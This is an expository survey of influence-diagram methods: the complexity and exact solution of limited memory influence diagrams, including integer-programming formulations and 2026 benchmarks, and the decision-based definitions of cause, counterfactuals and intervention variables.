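The model already allows for agreeing in advance. The best strategy is the best set of policies chosen together, before anyone observes anything, so two people who can meet beforehand will agree on a. Single policy updating left them at 5, but the LIMID's best expected utility is 10. Watching the same coin toss and acting on the result wouldn't help them either. They would follow a definite strategy for each way the coin could land, and the average of the two strategies' expected utilities can't exceed the higher one.

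Sharing an observation about the world with the other decision maker can help. In the diagram, this means adding an information arc.

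## Exact solvers for limited memory diagrams, 2012 to 2026

Single policy updating can stop at a strategy that isn't the best, as it did with the two people who could not communicate. Several later methods guarantee the best strategy for any limited memory influence diagram (LIMID), but all of them become very slow on some diagrams.

### Why small tables don't make a problem easy

*Solving Limited Memory Influence Diagrams* (Mauá, de Campos and Zaffalon, 2011) proves that finding the best strategy is NP-hard even when the diagram has treewidth two, at most one trail joins any two nodes, and no variable has more than three values.

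A story about repairs captures their proof. A machine is equally likely to have fault A, to have fault B, or to be working. Several technicians visit it in turn. Each must choose in advance which fault to repair, without seeing the machine or knowing what the others chose. If technician i works on the fault that the machine has, the repair fails with probability tᵢ. The team earns 1 if the machine works at the end, so its expected utility is

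1 − ⅓ × (product of tᵢ for those working on A) − ⅓ × (product of tᵢ for those working on B)

Multiplying the two products together gives the same number however the team divides the work, so their sum is smallest when they are equal. The team therefore wants two groups of equal skill. Now take any list of positive whole numbers, rescale it to add up to 2, and set tᵢ = 2^(−vᵢ), where vᵢ is the i-th rescaled number. The team can reach an expected utility of 2/3 only if the list splits into two parts with equal sums. For the list 1, 2, 3, putting the 3 on its own gives 0.667, while putting the 1 on its own gives 0.630. Deciding whether a list has an equal split is the partition problem, a standard NP-complete problem, so a fast method for all LIMIDs would also solve that. (The full proof has to deal with rounding the tᵢ as well.)

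Each policy table here has only one row, and the value of any one strategy is quick to compute. The problem is hard because n technicians have 2ⁿ strategies, and each technician's best choice depends on the choices of all the others. If each technician could see the machine, the problem would be trivial, because each would work on whatever fault the machine had.

Finding a nearly optimal strategy is sometimes easier than finding an optimal one. Mauá, de Campos and Zaffalon (2012), in *The Complexity of Approximately Solving Influence Diagrams*, show that if both the treewidth and the number of values per variable are bounded, an algorithm can find a strategy within any chosen percentage of the best expected utility in polynomial time. If variables can have any number of values, no such algorithm exists unless P = NP. The guarantee has had little practical use so far, and in the 2011 experiments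 the approximate algorithm was usually slower than the exact one.

### Keeping every strategy that might still win

That exact algorithm is now known as multiple policy updating. Unlike single policy updating, which keeps and improves one strategy, it builds strategies piece by piece and discards a piece only when another is at least as good in every situation.

For example, in the pig breeder's problem, we can start with the last month and work out what each policy for month 3 earns on average, in kroner, from a healthy pig and from an ill one.

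| Policy for month 3 | Pig healthy in month 3 | Pig ill in month 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Never treat | 860 | 370 |
| Always treat | 830 | 550 |
| Treat if the test is positive | 857 | 514 |
| Treat if the test is negative | 833 | 406 |

Treating only after a negative test earns less than treating only after a positive one, whether the pig is healthy or ill. We can therefore drop that policy without knowing anything about the earlier months. We keep the other three because which is best depends on how likely the pig is to be ill. Combining them with the four policies for month 2 gives 12 pairs, of which only four remain after the same comparison. Adding month 1 gives 16 complete strategies to compare instead of 64, and the best earns the same 727 as before.

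With the technicians, the method discards only partial strategies that tie, because any assignment that does better against fault A does worse against fault B. The number of partial strategies can therefore double with each technician.

Random diagrams are easier to solve. Mauá and colleagues generated 1,620 of them and allowed 12 hours for each. Their method solved about 96 per cent, including some with 10⁶⁴ strategies, and never kept more than about a million partial strategies at once. The only earlier exact method that avoided trying every strategy solved 68 per cent. Both methods failed on every diagram in the hardest groups, where a decision's options and observations could combine in up to 64 ways.

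### Searching with optimistic bounds

Branch-and-bound search goes through the decision tree one branch at a time and skips any branch that cannot beat the best result so far. To identify branches it can skip, the solver needs an upper limit on the value of each branch. *Solving Multistage Influence Diagrams using Branch-and-Bound Search* (2012), which credits the idea to Pearl, describes the first practical version for ordinary influence diagrams.

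Khaled, Hansen and Yuan (2013) adapted branch and bound to LIMIDs in *Solving Limited-Memory Influence Diagrams Using Branch-and-Bound Search*. They compute upper bounds by giving the decision maker extra information, the same method that produced the bound of 732 for the pig breeder. They also merge branches that differ only in what the decision maker has forgotten, a form of the coalescence that SRI's analysts used in the 1970s. In one test, a robot in a maze senses only the walls next to it and forgets earlier readings. With ten moves, the robot has about 10¹⁵⁶ strategies, and the search finished in 50 minutes.

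However, their proof that the merged search finds the best strategy has a gap. Suppose one person sees a coin and raises their left or right hand. A second person sees only the hand, and the pair wins if the second person names the coin's side. They can win every time by agreeing on a code beforehand. The search merges "heads, left hand" with "tails, left hand" because the second person can't tell them apart, and it gives the merged branch a single value. It computes that value from the coin's probabilities without accounting for the code, so it calculates the chance of winning as one half. The maze robot remembers its moves but not its readings, so its moves could also serve as a code, and the strategy found for it may not be the best.

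### Turning the diagram into a linear program

Another approach is to translate the diagram into a mixed-integer linear program, a type of problem that commercial software already solves well. Solving one means finding the values of variables that maximise their weighted sum, subject to linear equations and inequalities, where some of the variables must be whole numbers. Airlines and factories use these programs for scheduling, and the solvers have improved for decades.

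Salo, Andelmin and Oliveira (2019), in *Decision Programming for Mixed-Integer Multi-Stage Optimization under Uncertainty*, published in a journal in 2022, give a translation that works for any LIMID. A path s is one complete scenario, with a value for every chance and decision node. Two numbers for each path can be worked out in advance: its utility U(s), and p(s), the product of the probabilities of its chance outcomes. The program has two kinds of variable:

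- z(d | k) is 1 if the policy picks option d when the decision maker knows k, and 0 if not
- π(s) is the probability of path s under the chosen strategy

The program is then to maximise Σ π(s) U(s), subject to

- Σ over d of z(d | k) = 1, for each decision and each k
- 0 ≤ π(s) ≤ p(s), for each path
- π(s) ≤ z(d | k), for each decision on the path

If the strategy doesn't follow a path s, at least one z on that path is 0, so π(s) is also 0. If it does, maximising expected utility raises π(s) to p(s), provided no utility is negative. We can ensure that by adding a constant to every utility.

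The driller's problem has eight paths and four z variables, one for each option after each report. We add 70 to every payoff. The best solution sets z to 1 for drilling after a positive report and for leaving after a negative one, which gives 0.24 × 270 + 0.14 × 0 + 0.62 × 70 = 108.2. Subtracting the 70 gives the familiar 38.2.

The program does not require the decision maker to remember anything. Histories that the decision maker can't tell apart share the same z variables, so forgetting reduces the number of variables. The solver also considers all decisions together, so it can't get stuck at a local optimum as single policy updating can. Salo and colleagues give the example of two people who can each reinforce a structure after seeing separate reports on its load, without knowing what the other has done. If each node has two states, there are eight z variables and 64 paths.

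The solver first lets each z be a fraction, which makes the program easy to solve and gives an upper bound, and then searches for whole-number solutions. The bound can be very loose. With fractions, the driller can half drill and half leave, and the program counts the gains from both, so the bound is 81, more than the 60 a clairvoyant could earn. Salo and colleagues suggest also requiring the path probabilities to add up to 1, which lowers the driller's bound to 60. *Solving influence diagrams via efficient mixed-integer programming formulations and heuristics* (Hankimaa, Herrala and colleagues, 2023) improved the formulation further and added a quick method for finding a good starting strategy for the solver.

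The larger problem is that the number of paths doubles with every yes-or-no variable. A pig breeder with twelve months of treatments instead of three would have 37 such variables and 137 billion paths. *Integer programming on the junction tree polytope for influence diagrams* (Parmentier, Cohen and colleagues, 2019) presents a program that avoids listing them. It works on the clusters of a rooted junction tree, with a variable for the probability of each combination of values within a cluster. Constraints ensure that neighbouring clusters give the same joint probabilities for the variables they share. The program's size depends mainly on treewidth, so for the breeder it grows roughly in proportion to the number of months.

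### Limits on risk and spending

A linear program can also include requirements that the older methods can't handle. Suppose the driller's lender allows at most a 10 per cent chance of a dry hole. This chance constraint adds one line to the program, which requires the π(s) of all paths with a dry hole to sum to at most 0.10. Drilling after a positive report has a 14 per cent chance of a dry hole, so the constraint excludes it, and the best remaining policy is never to drill.

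Randomizing never helped the driller before, but it does under this constraint. Drilling with probability 0.71 after a positive report would meet the lender's limit and earn 27.3 on average. The program can't find this policy because each z must be 0 or 1.

Terho and colleagues also warn that an observation that is nonrequisite for expected utility may become useful when risk also matters. Suppose the driller sees the result of a fair coin toss before deciding. Drilling only after a positive report and heads keeps the risk at 7 per cent and earns 19.1. Deleting the arrow from the coin to the decision is normally a harmless simplification, but here the driller would lose the entire 19.1.

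A budget limit works like a chance constraint that sets the allowed probability of overspending to zero. The same kind of constraint can express rules such as having to buy equipment before using it. Budgets matter most when a firm chooses among many projects, because money spent on one is not available for the others, so the firm can't judge them separately.

A cautious decision maker may also want to maximise something other than expected utility, such as conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average result in the worst cases, say the worst 20 per cent. Under the driller's usual policy, the worst 20 per cent consists of a 14 per cent chance of drilling a dry hole and another 6 per cent in which the driller leaves the site, so the CVaR is −0.14 × 70 / 0.20 = −49. Never drilling has a CVaR of 0, the best available. A less cautious driller could maximise expected utility subject to a CVaR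 of at least −50, and would keep the usual policy.

Methods that work backwards through the decisions can't maximise CVaR directly. Whether a loss of 70 is among the worst 20 per cent of outcomes depends on what happens on every other branch, so these methods can't choose the best decision on one branch without considering the others.

### The 2026 formulation

Terho and colleagues reduce the number of variables in Decision Programming by grouping paths that are always possible or impossible together. The driller decides without knowing whether there is oil, so any policy makes "oil, positive, drill" and "no oil, positive, drill" either both possible or both impossible. One variable can cover the pair, with their combined contribution of 0.24 × 200 − 0.14 × 70 = 38.2. This reduces the driller's eight path variables to four. In general, the new model averages out unobserved variables beforehand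 and needs one variable for each combination of decisions and observed chance outcomes.

The model also has a new constraint that allows at most one combination of decisions for each combination of observed chance outcomes. This stops the driller from half drilling and half leaving while collecting both gains in full, and the bound falls from 60 to exactly 38.2.

Their main test is a maintenance problem for a turbine and its sensor, both of which wear out. An operator sees the running hours and rough estimates of the condition of each, and chooses whether to inspect the sensor, the turbine or neither. After seeing any inspection results, the operator chooses between no maintenance and two levels of it. The problem has nine chance nodes, all naturally continuous, so the analyst must divide each into a few states. For each number of states, the researchers generated 50 instances with random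 but plausible numbers, and allowed an hour and 16 gigabytes of memory per instance. With the solver's default settings, the average times in seconds were as follows.

| States per chance node | New model | Junction trees | Decision Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.11 | 0.38 | 6.07 |
| 3 | 2.64 | 42.21 | Out of memory |
| 4 | 49.48 | 757.8 (10 of 50 solved) | Out of memory |
| 5 | 302.9 | Out of memory | Out of memory |
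| 6 | 1,111 | Out of memory | Out of memory |

The new model solved every instance. The averages leave out unsolved instances, so the 757.8 seconds for junction trees understates how long they take with four states. Most of the difference comes from model size. With six states there are about 90 million paths, but the operator observes only five of the nine chance nodes, so the new model has about 70,000 variables. Turning off some of the solver's automatic simplifications and heuristics reduced the new model's average at six states to 322 seconds.

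In a second experiment, a wildcatter chooses which of several geological tests to order, all at once, before deciding whether to drill. With six tests, the new model took 10 seconds on average, compared with 804 for junction trees and 1,878 for Decision Programming. Nearly all of the junction trees' time was spent building the program, which then took only about 8 seconds to solve, so better software for building it might close much of the gap. The new model could solve the problem with seven tests but ran out of memory with eight.

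The third test was to maximise conditional value at risk (CVaR) for the restoration of a Finnish lake. With nine states per node, the new model took about a second, while junction trees averaged 3,080 seconds on the 37 instances they solved.

Junction trees remain better for problems that repeat the same structure over time. They are faster than the new model when the wildcatter can see each test's result before ordering the next, because their bounds are tighter. They would also suit the twelve-month pig breeding problem. The breeder sees every test result and makes every treatment decision, so the new model would need 2²⁴ (about 17 million) variables to represent the tests and treatments, even though each decision uses only one test result. If a problem has no unobserved variables, the new model's only advantage over Decision Programming is its extra constraint.

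The experiments compare only linear programs, so they don't show how the new model would perform against multiple policy updating. The turbine problem also has just two decisions, which suits a model whose size depends on what is decided and observed. Terho and colleagues found no formulation that was fastest on every problem, and they call for clearer guidance on which to choose.

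## Defining cause by what decisions can change, 1990 to 1995

Solving an influence diagram doesn't require knowing which arrows are causal. The driller earns 38.2 whichever way the arrow between Oil and Report points, as long as the tables match. The meaning of the arrows matters when someone considers an action that isn't in the diagram, such as the manager's plan to reduce defects by making it harder to complain. To advise that manager, an analyst needs to know what it means for one variable to cause another.

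### Why analysts avoided the word

People choose actions for their effects, so decision analysis is inherently about causes, but analysts avoided causal language. *A Decision-Based View of Causality* (Heckerman and Shachter, 2013), a paper from 1994, attributes this largely to the lack of a precise definition. In a later chapter, *Pearl Causality and the Value of Control*, Shachter and Heckerman (2016) recall that the subject had long been "taboo" and find this ironic, since much of their field rests on causal ideas. The taboo wasn't complete, since the 1990 book in which Howard argued for "relevance", *Influence diagrams, belief nets and decision analysis*, also has a chapter by T. Speed with "causality" in its title.

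Howard's own chapter supplied much of what was needed to define cause. It formalised a method that SRI's analysts had used for clairvoyance in the 1970s, which was to use a separate variable for the outcome of each option. For a smoker, one variable is whether they would get cancer if they continued, and the other is whether they would get it if they quit. The smoker's choice does not change either variable.

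Heckerman and Shachter used this device to define cause. They revised their 1994 definition in two 1995 papers, *A Definition and Graphical Representation for Causality* and the fuller *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning*.

### Acts, states and consequences

They started from Leonard Savage's 1954 account of decisions. In Savage's example, a cook has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth, unbroken egg that may be bad. The possible acts are to break the sixth egg into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away. The state of the world is whether the sixth egg is good. The consequence might be a six-egg omelette, or no omelette and five wasted eggs. The act and the state together determine the consequence, so all the uncertainty is about the state.

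The cook can find out the state by breaking the egg, but usually nobody can. A smoker who may continue or quit, and may or may not get cancer, is in one of four states:

- cancer only after continuing
- cancer only after quitting
- cancer either way
- no cancer either way

A smoker who quits never learns for certain what would have happened if they had continued. In general, with a acts and c consequences there are at most cᵃ states to distinguish, which is 2² = 4 in this example. In 1923, before Savage, the statistician Jerzy Neyman was already comparing the yields that different crops would have had on the same plot, although only one could grow there.

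### Unresponsiveness and cause

Let X[S, D] be the value that a variable X takes in state S if the decision maker chooses act D. X is unresponsive to the decisions if, in every state that the decision maker thinks possible, and for any two acts D₁ and D₂,

X[S, D₁] = X[S, D₂]

Oil is unresponsive to the driller's decision, because drilling doesn't change whether the rock contains oil. Strike is responsive, because at a site with oil, the driller gets a strike by drilling but not by leaving.

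Often a decision affects one variable only by way of another. X is unresponsive to the decisions in states limited by Y if, again for every possible state and any two acts,

Y[S, D₁] = Y[S, D₂] implies X[S, D₁] = X[S, D₂]

In other words, the decision maker can't change X without also changing Y. Y can be a set of variables, and it can include decisions.

Heckerman and Shachter then define a set of variables C, not including x, as a cause of x with respect to the decisions D if x is unresponsive to D in states limited by C and no smaller part of C meets this condition. On this definition, a variable that no decision can change has no causes, and neither does a decision, since the decision maker sets it.

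### A recommendation that the patient may ignore

Their main example is a version of a problem from Angrist, Imbens and Rubin. A physician recommends for or against taking a drug. The patient then takes it or doesn't, and recovers or doesn't. The diagram has one decision, Recommend, and two chance variables, Taken and Cured. Patients react to the advice in four ways.

| Type of patient | After a recommendation for the drug | After a recommendation against it |
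|---|---|---|
| Complier | Takes it | Doesn't take it |
| Defier | Doesn't take it | Takes it |
| Always taker | Takes it | Takes it |
| Never taker | Doesn't take it | Doesn't take it |

Patients also react to the drug in one of four ways. It may help them, so that they recover only if they take it, or hurt them, so that they recover only if they don't. Otherwise, they recover whether or not they take it, or they don't recover in either case.

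Under each of two recommendations, the patient either takes the drug or doesn't, and either recovers or doesn't, which makes 2⁴ = 16 conceivable states. Heckerman and Shachter rule out the four in which the patient makes the same choice about the drug whatever the advice, but recovers after only one of the recommendations. Eight of the remaining 12 states are for compliers and defiers, who may react to the drug in any of the four ways. The other four are for always takers and never takers, who either recover or don't.

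In all 12 states, if the recommendation makes no difference to Taken, it makes none to Cured. So Cured is unresponsive to Recommend in states limited by Taken. Cured does respond to Recommend in some states, because a complier who is helped by the drug recovers only if the physician recommends it. Taken is therefore a cause of Cured with respect to Recommend. Recommend is also a cause, since nothing can change while all the decisions stay the same, so a variable can have several alternative sets of causes.

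The conclusion about Taken depends on ruling out those four states. If the recommendation itself reassured some patients and helped them recover, a never taker might get better only after receiving it, and Taken would no longer be a cause on its own.

### A bet on a fair coin

An unresponsive variable is always probabilistically independent of the decisions, but an independent variable can still be responsive. Suppose someone bets on the toss of a fair coin, and the person tossing it doesn't know the bet. If the coin lands heads, a bet on heads wins and a bet on tails loses, and the reverse holds if it lands tails. Whichever way the coin lands, the bet determines whether the person wins, so Win is responsive to Bet. But the probability of winning is one half for either bet, so Win is independent of Bet, and the connection wouldn't show in any record of bets and wins, however long. If the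 coin landed heads 60 per cent of the time, the probability of winning would be 0.6 for a bet on heads and 0.4 for a bet on tails, and the connection would show.

Limited unresponsiveness has an even looser link to probability. Suppose half of the physician's patients are compliers who recover only if they take the drug, and the other half are never takers who recover without it. Among patients who skip the drug, all recover if the physician recommended it, because only never takers ignore that advice. If the physician advised against it, only half of those who skip it recover. So Cured depends on Recommend given Taken, even though the advice affects recovery only through the drug. In 1994, Heckerman and Shachter had stated that limited unresponsiveness guarantees conditional independence and used this to prove a theorem about reading causes from diagrams, but their 1995 papers reversed that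 claim.

### Where ordinary arrows mislead

Arrows into chance nodes represent probabilistic dependence, so an ordinary influence diagram can misstate cause in two ways.

An influence diagram can have an arrow between two variables even when the first does not directly cause the second. If the physician's diagram leaves out the type of patient, it needs an arrow from Recommend to Cured, as well as the path through Taken. A reader who takes every arrow as a direct cause would wrongly conclude that the recommendation can cure patients by itself.

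An influence diagram can also lack an arrow from a cause to its effect. If the gambler's diagram includes the coin, both Bet and Coin have arrows into Win. If the analyst leaves the coin out, Win has probability one half whatever the bet, so the diagram needs no arrow from Bet to Win.

The 1994 paper dealt with the missing arrows by introducing the causal influence diagram, which it defined as an influence diagram in which every chance variable is unresponsive to the decisions in states limited by its parents. A diagram in which Win has no parents fails this test, and adding the arrow from Bet to Win fixes it. The analyst only has to check each chance node against its own parents. Heckerman and Shachter proved that if every node passes, then whenever a set of chance nodes blocks every path of arrows from the decisions to a variable, that variable is unresponsive to the decisions in states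 limited by that set.

However, a diagram can pass the test even if it has superfluous arrows. The physician's diagram still qualifies with its misleading arrow from Recommend to Cured. The driller's diagram also qualifies with the arrow from Report to Oil, because the choice to drill changes neither Report nor Oil. The 1994 sense therefore allows arrows from effect to cause, which makes it too weak for defining an agent's incentives.

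### Mapping variables and canonical form

A diagram can represent causes more accurately if it contains the state of the world as well as its consequences. The whole state is too unwieldy for one node, so Heckerman and Shachter divide it into mapping variables. The mapping variable X(Y) specifies which value X would take for each value of Y. For example, the four values of Taken(Recommend) are the complier, defier, always taker and never taker in the table above. Taken is a deterministic function of Recommend and Taken(Recommend).

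Cured(Taken), the patient's reaction to the drug, is harder to define. An always taker takes the drug whatever the recommendation, so changing the recommendation can't show whether the drug helps that patient. Heckerman and Shachter add a decision that sets Taken directly, such as giving the drug without the patient's knowledge. This decision doesn't have to be possible in practice, but it must affect Cured only through the drug.

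An influence diagram is in canonical form if every responsive chance variable is a descendant of a decision, and every chance variable that descends from a decision is deterministic. To build one, the analyst:

1. lists the chance variables, with the unresponsive ones first
2. finds a set of causes for each responsive variable among the decisions and the variables earlier in the list
3. adds a mapping variable from those causes to the responsive variable, and makes the responsive variable a function of the two
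4. works out which of the unresponsive variables, including the mapping variables, depend on one another

All the uncertainty is now in variables that the decisions can't change. The drilling diagram with Strike is already in canonical form, because Strike is a function of Drill and Oil. Strike(Drill) has only two possible values, a strike if the driller drills or no strike either way, and these correspond exactly to oil and no oil.

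Canonical form generalises the form Howard devised for clairvoyance, which had no mapping variables from one chance variable to another. Nobody can observe a smoker's mapping variable from smoking to cancer, but a test of how susceptible the lung tissue is to smoke would give evidence about it. No such test could be worth more than knowing the mapping variable itself.

Canonical form requires more probabilities than ordinary tables do. The ordinary table for Taken needs two, and its mapping variable needs three. If a patient could choose among four doses and respond in three ways, the ordinary table would need eight probabilities and the mapping variable would need 3⁴ − 1 = 80. Independence assumptions often reduce the number, but an expert may find it confusing to judge how a person's result under one dose relates to their result under another.

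### What would have happened otherwise

The extra probabilities make it possible to answer counterfactual questions of the kind courts face. For example, if the physician recommended the drug and the patient took it and recovered, would the patient have recovered if the physician had advised against it?

Suppose 60 per cent of patients are compliers, 20 per cent always takers and 20 per cent never takers. Independently of this, the drug helps 30 per cent, another 30 per cent recover either way, and 40 per cent recover neither way. The method is to duplicate the part of the diagram that responds to the decision:

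1. Make second copies of Recommend, Taken and Cured. Keep one copy of each mapping variable, since the decision can't change them, and connect it to both halves.
2. In the first half, enter what happened: recommended, taken and cured.
3. In the second half, enter the recommendation against the drug.
4. Compute the probability of Cured in the second half with any Bayesian network program.

The patient took the drug, so the patient is a complier with probability 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75 and otherwise an always taker. The patient recovered after taking it, so the drug helped with probability 0.5, and otherwise the patient would have recovered without it. The patient would have stayed ill after the opposite advice only if the patient was a complier and the drug helped. The probability that the patient would have recovered after the opposite advice is therefore 1 − 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.625.

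An ordinary influence diagram does not contain enough information for this. In the table below, Population A has the numbers just used. Patients in Population B respond to advice the same way but respond differently to the drug.

| | Population A | Population B |
|---|---|---|
| Drug helps | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Drug hurts | 0 | 0.3 |
| Recovers either way | 0.3 | 0 |
| Recovers neither way | 0.4 | 0.1 |
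| Chance of recovery with the drug | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Chance of recovery without it | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Chance that our patient would have recovered after the opposite advice | 0.625 | 0.25 |

The ordinary diagram contains only the two chances of recovery, which are the same in both populations. But in Population B, everyone who recovers with the drug would have stayed ill without it, so our patient would have recovered only if they were an always taker, someone who would have taken the drug anyway.

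### The link to Pearl's equations

Pearl was developing a causal model of his own in the same years, in which every variable x has an extra node x̂ that either leaves x alone or sets it to a value. Each variable obeys a structural equation,

x = f(parents of x, x̂, ε)

where ε is a random disturbance. Heckerman and Shachter prove that canonical form yields the same equations. If the decisions are one such x̂ for every variable, and the parents of x together with x̂ are causes of x, then

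x = f(parents of x, x̂, x(parents of x, x̂))

Pearl's disturbance is thus a mapping variable. The translation also works in reverse, so each kind of model can express the other.

Canonical form and Pearl's model differ in size because Pearl's disturbances must be independent of one another, while mapping variables need not be. Suppose a gene with two variants affects both how patients react to advice and how they react to the drug. Canonical form needs one probability for the gene and three for each of the two mapping variables under each variant, for a total of 13. In Pearl's model, Taken is a function of the advice and the gene. There are 16 such functions, so its disturbance needs 15 probabilities. Cured needs another 15, and the gene needs one, for a total of 31.

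Heckerman and Shachter also thought they had found a better starting point than Pearl, who took the idea of setting a variable as basic. They argued that we can't recognise such an action without already knowing about causes. Their example is giving someone a large sum of stolen money and telling them it is stolen. This sets the person's wealth, but if they care where the money came from, the gift also affects their happiness directly, so it isn't an intervention on wealth alone. Limited unresponsiveness lets us define the difference, since an intervention on wealth must leave happiness the same unless wealth changes.

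However, someone who judges that happiness would be the same is still making a causal judgement. Heckerman and Shachter explain causes among chance variables by the effects of decisions, and they assume that people know what their own decisions can change. They report from experience, not from an experiment, that decision makers are comfortable with such questions.

Later theorists tried to infer causal beliefs from choices instead of asking about them. In *Causality*, Schenone (2018) gives axioms for a person's preferences that hold exactly when a unique causal graph represents those preferences. In *Subjective Causality*, Halpern and Piermont (2024) derive a causal model, probabilities and utilities from preferences among interventions, and show when the causal model is unique. An outsider could then test whether someone's choices fit any causal model, but only by offering choices among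 interventions.

### Is an ordinary diagram enough for decisions?

Heckerman and Shachter concede that an ordinary influence diagram is adequate for making decisions and say it fails only for counterfactuals. The physician's example supports them. Recommending the drug gives a recovery probability of 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.54, and advising against it gives 0.36. These figures are the same in both populations, so the physician can decide without knowing which one the patients come from.

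But the concession holds only if the tables already describe what each decision would bring about. Suppose a gene causes both lung cancer and the desire to smoke, and smoking itself is harmless. An analyst who fills in the table from cancer rates among smokers and non-smokers will advise people to quit for no reason. The solver will process the table correctly, and nothing in the definition of an ordinary diagram will show the analyst that the table is wrong.

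The ordinary diagram also can't give a limit on the value of information from a test, because it is the same for both populations and the limit is different. Learning each patient's reaction to the drug before giving advice would be worth nothing to the physician in Population A, where the drug hurts nobody and we are ignoring its price. In Population B, the physician would advise against the drug for the 30 per cent of patients it hurts, and the overall recovery rate would rise from 0.54 to 0.72.

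The 1994 paper also points out that past results can bear on a new decision. Suppose our patient falls ill again and reacts to the drug as before. Taking it raises the chance of recovery from 0.5 to 1 in Population A, and from 0 to 1 in Population B. If the drug costs 60 per cent of what a recovery is worth, the patient should take it only in Population B.

In both cases the analyst could manage with a larger ordinary diagram that has a node for the result of a particular test, or for the second illness, with probabilities that a physician could estimate from other patients. The concession therefore holds once the analyst knows which observations and decisions to include. But the analyst cannot use an ordinary diagram to put a limit on the value of tests that nobody has designed yet.

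This bears on a long dispute about whether counterfactuals belong in such models. In *Causal Inference without Counterfactuals*, Dawid (2000) objects that nobody can observe them or check the assumptions made about them, and argues that we don't need them to infer the likely effects of an action. The two populations illustrate the objection because a trial that gives the drug to some patients and withholds it from others would find the same recovery rates, 0.6 and 0.3, in both. Pearl (2000) defends counterfactuals in a published reply, *The Logic of Counterfactuals in Causal Inference*. The argument has continued over medical treatment, where *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals* (2023) calls a recent approach by Pearl and others "dangerously misguided".

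### Causes that change with the options

Because the definition is relative to a set of decisions, the same two variables can be cause and effect for one decision and not for another. Heckerman and Shachter ask whether a person's gender is a cause of breast cancer. Somebody might believe that changing an embryo's chromosomes at conception would change the risk of cancer, but only through the change in gender, and that a sex-change operation at birth would not change the risk. Gender is then a cause with respect to the chromosome change but not the operation. Heckerman and Shachter conclude that the unqualified statement "gender is a cause of breast cancer" makes no sense here.

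One could argue that "gender" is too vague, since the operation changes anatomy and the surgery at conception changes chromosomes, and that a separate variable for each would remove the disagreement. In their other example, a gas in a cylinder with a movable lid, both variables are clearly defined, but the direction of cause still depends on what we do to the cylinder. If we put weights on the lid, we set the pressure, which determines the volume. Fixing the lid in place instead sets the volume, which then determines the pressure, and we can't do both at once.

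Defining causes relative to decisions saves work. A physician who can't alter a patient's genes doesn't have to determine whether the genes cause the patient's reactions, and can treat the two as merely dependent.

A drawback of this definition is that causal statements may no longer hold when the options change. In Shachter and Heckerman's version of the drug problem, a gene has no causal role until someone adds gene therapy as a decision. If the therapy also has a side effect on recovery, the gene and the drug together are still not a cause of recovery, but the therapy and the drug together are. An analyst who adds a decision to a diagram must therefore reconsider arrows elsewhere in it.

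With few decisions, the definition also gives some strange results. In the coin bet, let Match be whether the bet agrees with the coin. Match and Win are always both true or both false, so each is a cause of the other with respect to Bet. This symmetry ends if the person tossing the coin might cheat, because a matching bet could then lose. For the driller, the oil in the rock isn't a cause of a strike or of the seismic report, since drilling doesn't change it. If Drill is the only decision, the definition gives no reason to prefer an arrow from Oil to Report over the reverse.

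Heckerman and Shachter answer that the decisions can be imaginary. If we imagine a way to put oil into the rock, oil becomes a cause of the report and, together with drilling, of the strike. But we have to specify what the imaginary action changes directly. If the machinery that pumps in the oil is noisy, it might also disturb the seismic reading, and then oil alone would no longer be a cause of the report.

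## Intervention variables as nodes in the diagram, 1993 to today

An imaginary action, such as pumping oil into the rock, can have its own node in the diagram. In the early 1990s several researchers began giving chance variables an extra parent that represents outside intervention. This turns many causal questions into questions about conditional independence, which analysts already knew how to read off a graph.

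### Seeing a well and ordering one

Suppose an investor studies the records of many sites like the driller's. At each site, a local driller saw a seismic report and drilled only if it was positive. The records include each well's earnings but not the seismic reports. The wells earned $100,500 on average, and 63 per cent struck oil. The investor buys a large number of new sites and drills on all of them, expecting an average of $100,500 per well. The new wells earn $11,000 on average, because only 30 per cent of the new sites have oil.

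The records were accurate, but the drillers had chosen where to drill. Oil in the rock makes a well profitable, and it also makes a positive report more likely, which in turn makes drilling more likely. Statisticians call this confounding, which means that the action and its result share a cause.

It is therefore easy to confuse the probability of a strike given that we see a well, P(strike | drill) = 0.632, with the probability of a strike if someone orders a well regardless of the report, P(strike | do(drill)) = 0.3. Pearl recalls on his blog that he first wrote an intervention as Set(X = x), in 1993, and later changed it to do(X = x).

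### An extra parent

To put the investor's order in the diagram, we add a node F with an arrow into Drill. F has three settings:

- idle: the driller follows the usual policy
- drill: Drill equals "drill", whatever the report
- leave: Drill equals "leave", whatever the report

Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines called such nodes policy variables in their 1993 book *Causation, Prediction, and Search*, and Pearl used them in a short comment published the same year. Dawid, who calls them regime indicators, used them in a 2002 paper on influence diagrams. A graph that includes them is called an augmented graph. F has no probabilities of its own, so we don't need to specify how probable an intervention is, only the probabilities of other variables given a setting of F.

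The effect of an intervention follows from the usual product formula. Take any graph with variables X₁ to Xₙ, and add a node F for one of them, Xₖ. While F is idle, nothing has changed:

P(x₁, …, xₙ | F = idle) = product over all i of P(xᵢ | parents of Xᵢ)

Setting F to a value a changes only the table for Xₖ. Its entry becomes 1 if xₖ = a and 0 otherwise, so

P(x₁, …, xₙ | F = a) = product over all i except k of P(xᵢ | parents of Xᵢ), if xₖ = a

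and the probability is 0 if xₖ is anything else. This is the truncated factorisation, and it is also the distribution given do(Xₖ = a). In an augmented graph, then, do(Xₖ = a) is ordinary conditioning on F = a. The records and the investor's order compare as follows.

| | Wells in the records (F idle, Drill = drill) | Wells the investor orders (F = drill) |
|---|---|---|
| Oil, positive report | 0.632 | 0.24 |
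| Oil, negative report | 0 | 0.06 |
| No oil, positive report | 0.368 | 0.14 |
| No oil, negative report | 0 | 0.56 |
| Average payoff | 100.5 | 11 |

Influence diagrams had always handled a decision by dropping its factor from the product of conditional probabilities. The new step was to do the same when intervening on a variable that no one normally sets. Pearl (1995), in *Causal diagrams for empirical research*, credits Spirtes and colleagues with the first graphical account of interventions and notes that Robins had an equivalent formula in 1986.

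### Causal claims as independences

Dawid (2024), in *What Is a Causal Graph?*, uses the intervention variable F to define a causal effect. X has no causal effect on Y if the distribution of Y is the same whatever value someone sets X to. In the graph, Y is then independent of F, meaning that the distribution of Y doesn't change with F. This independence is unusual because F isn't random, but the d-separation rule still works for it.

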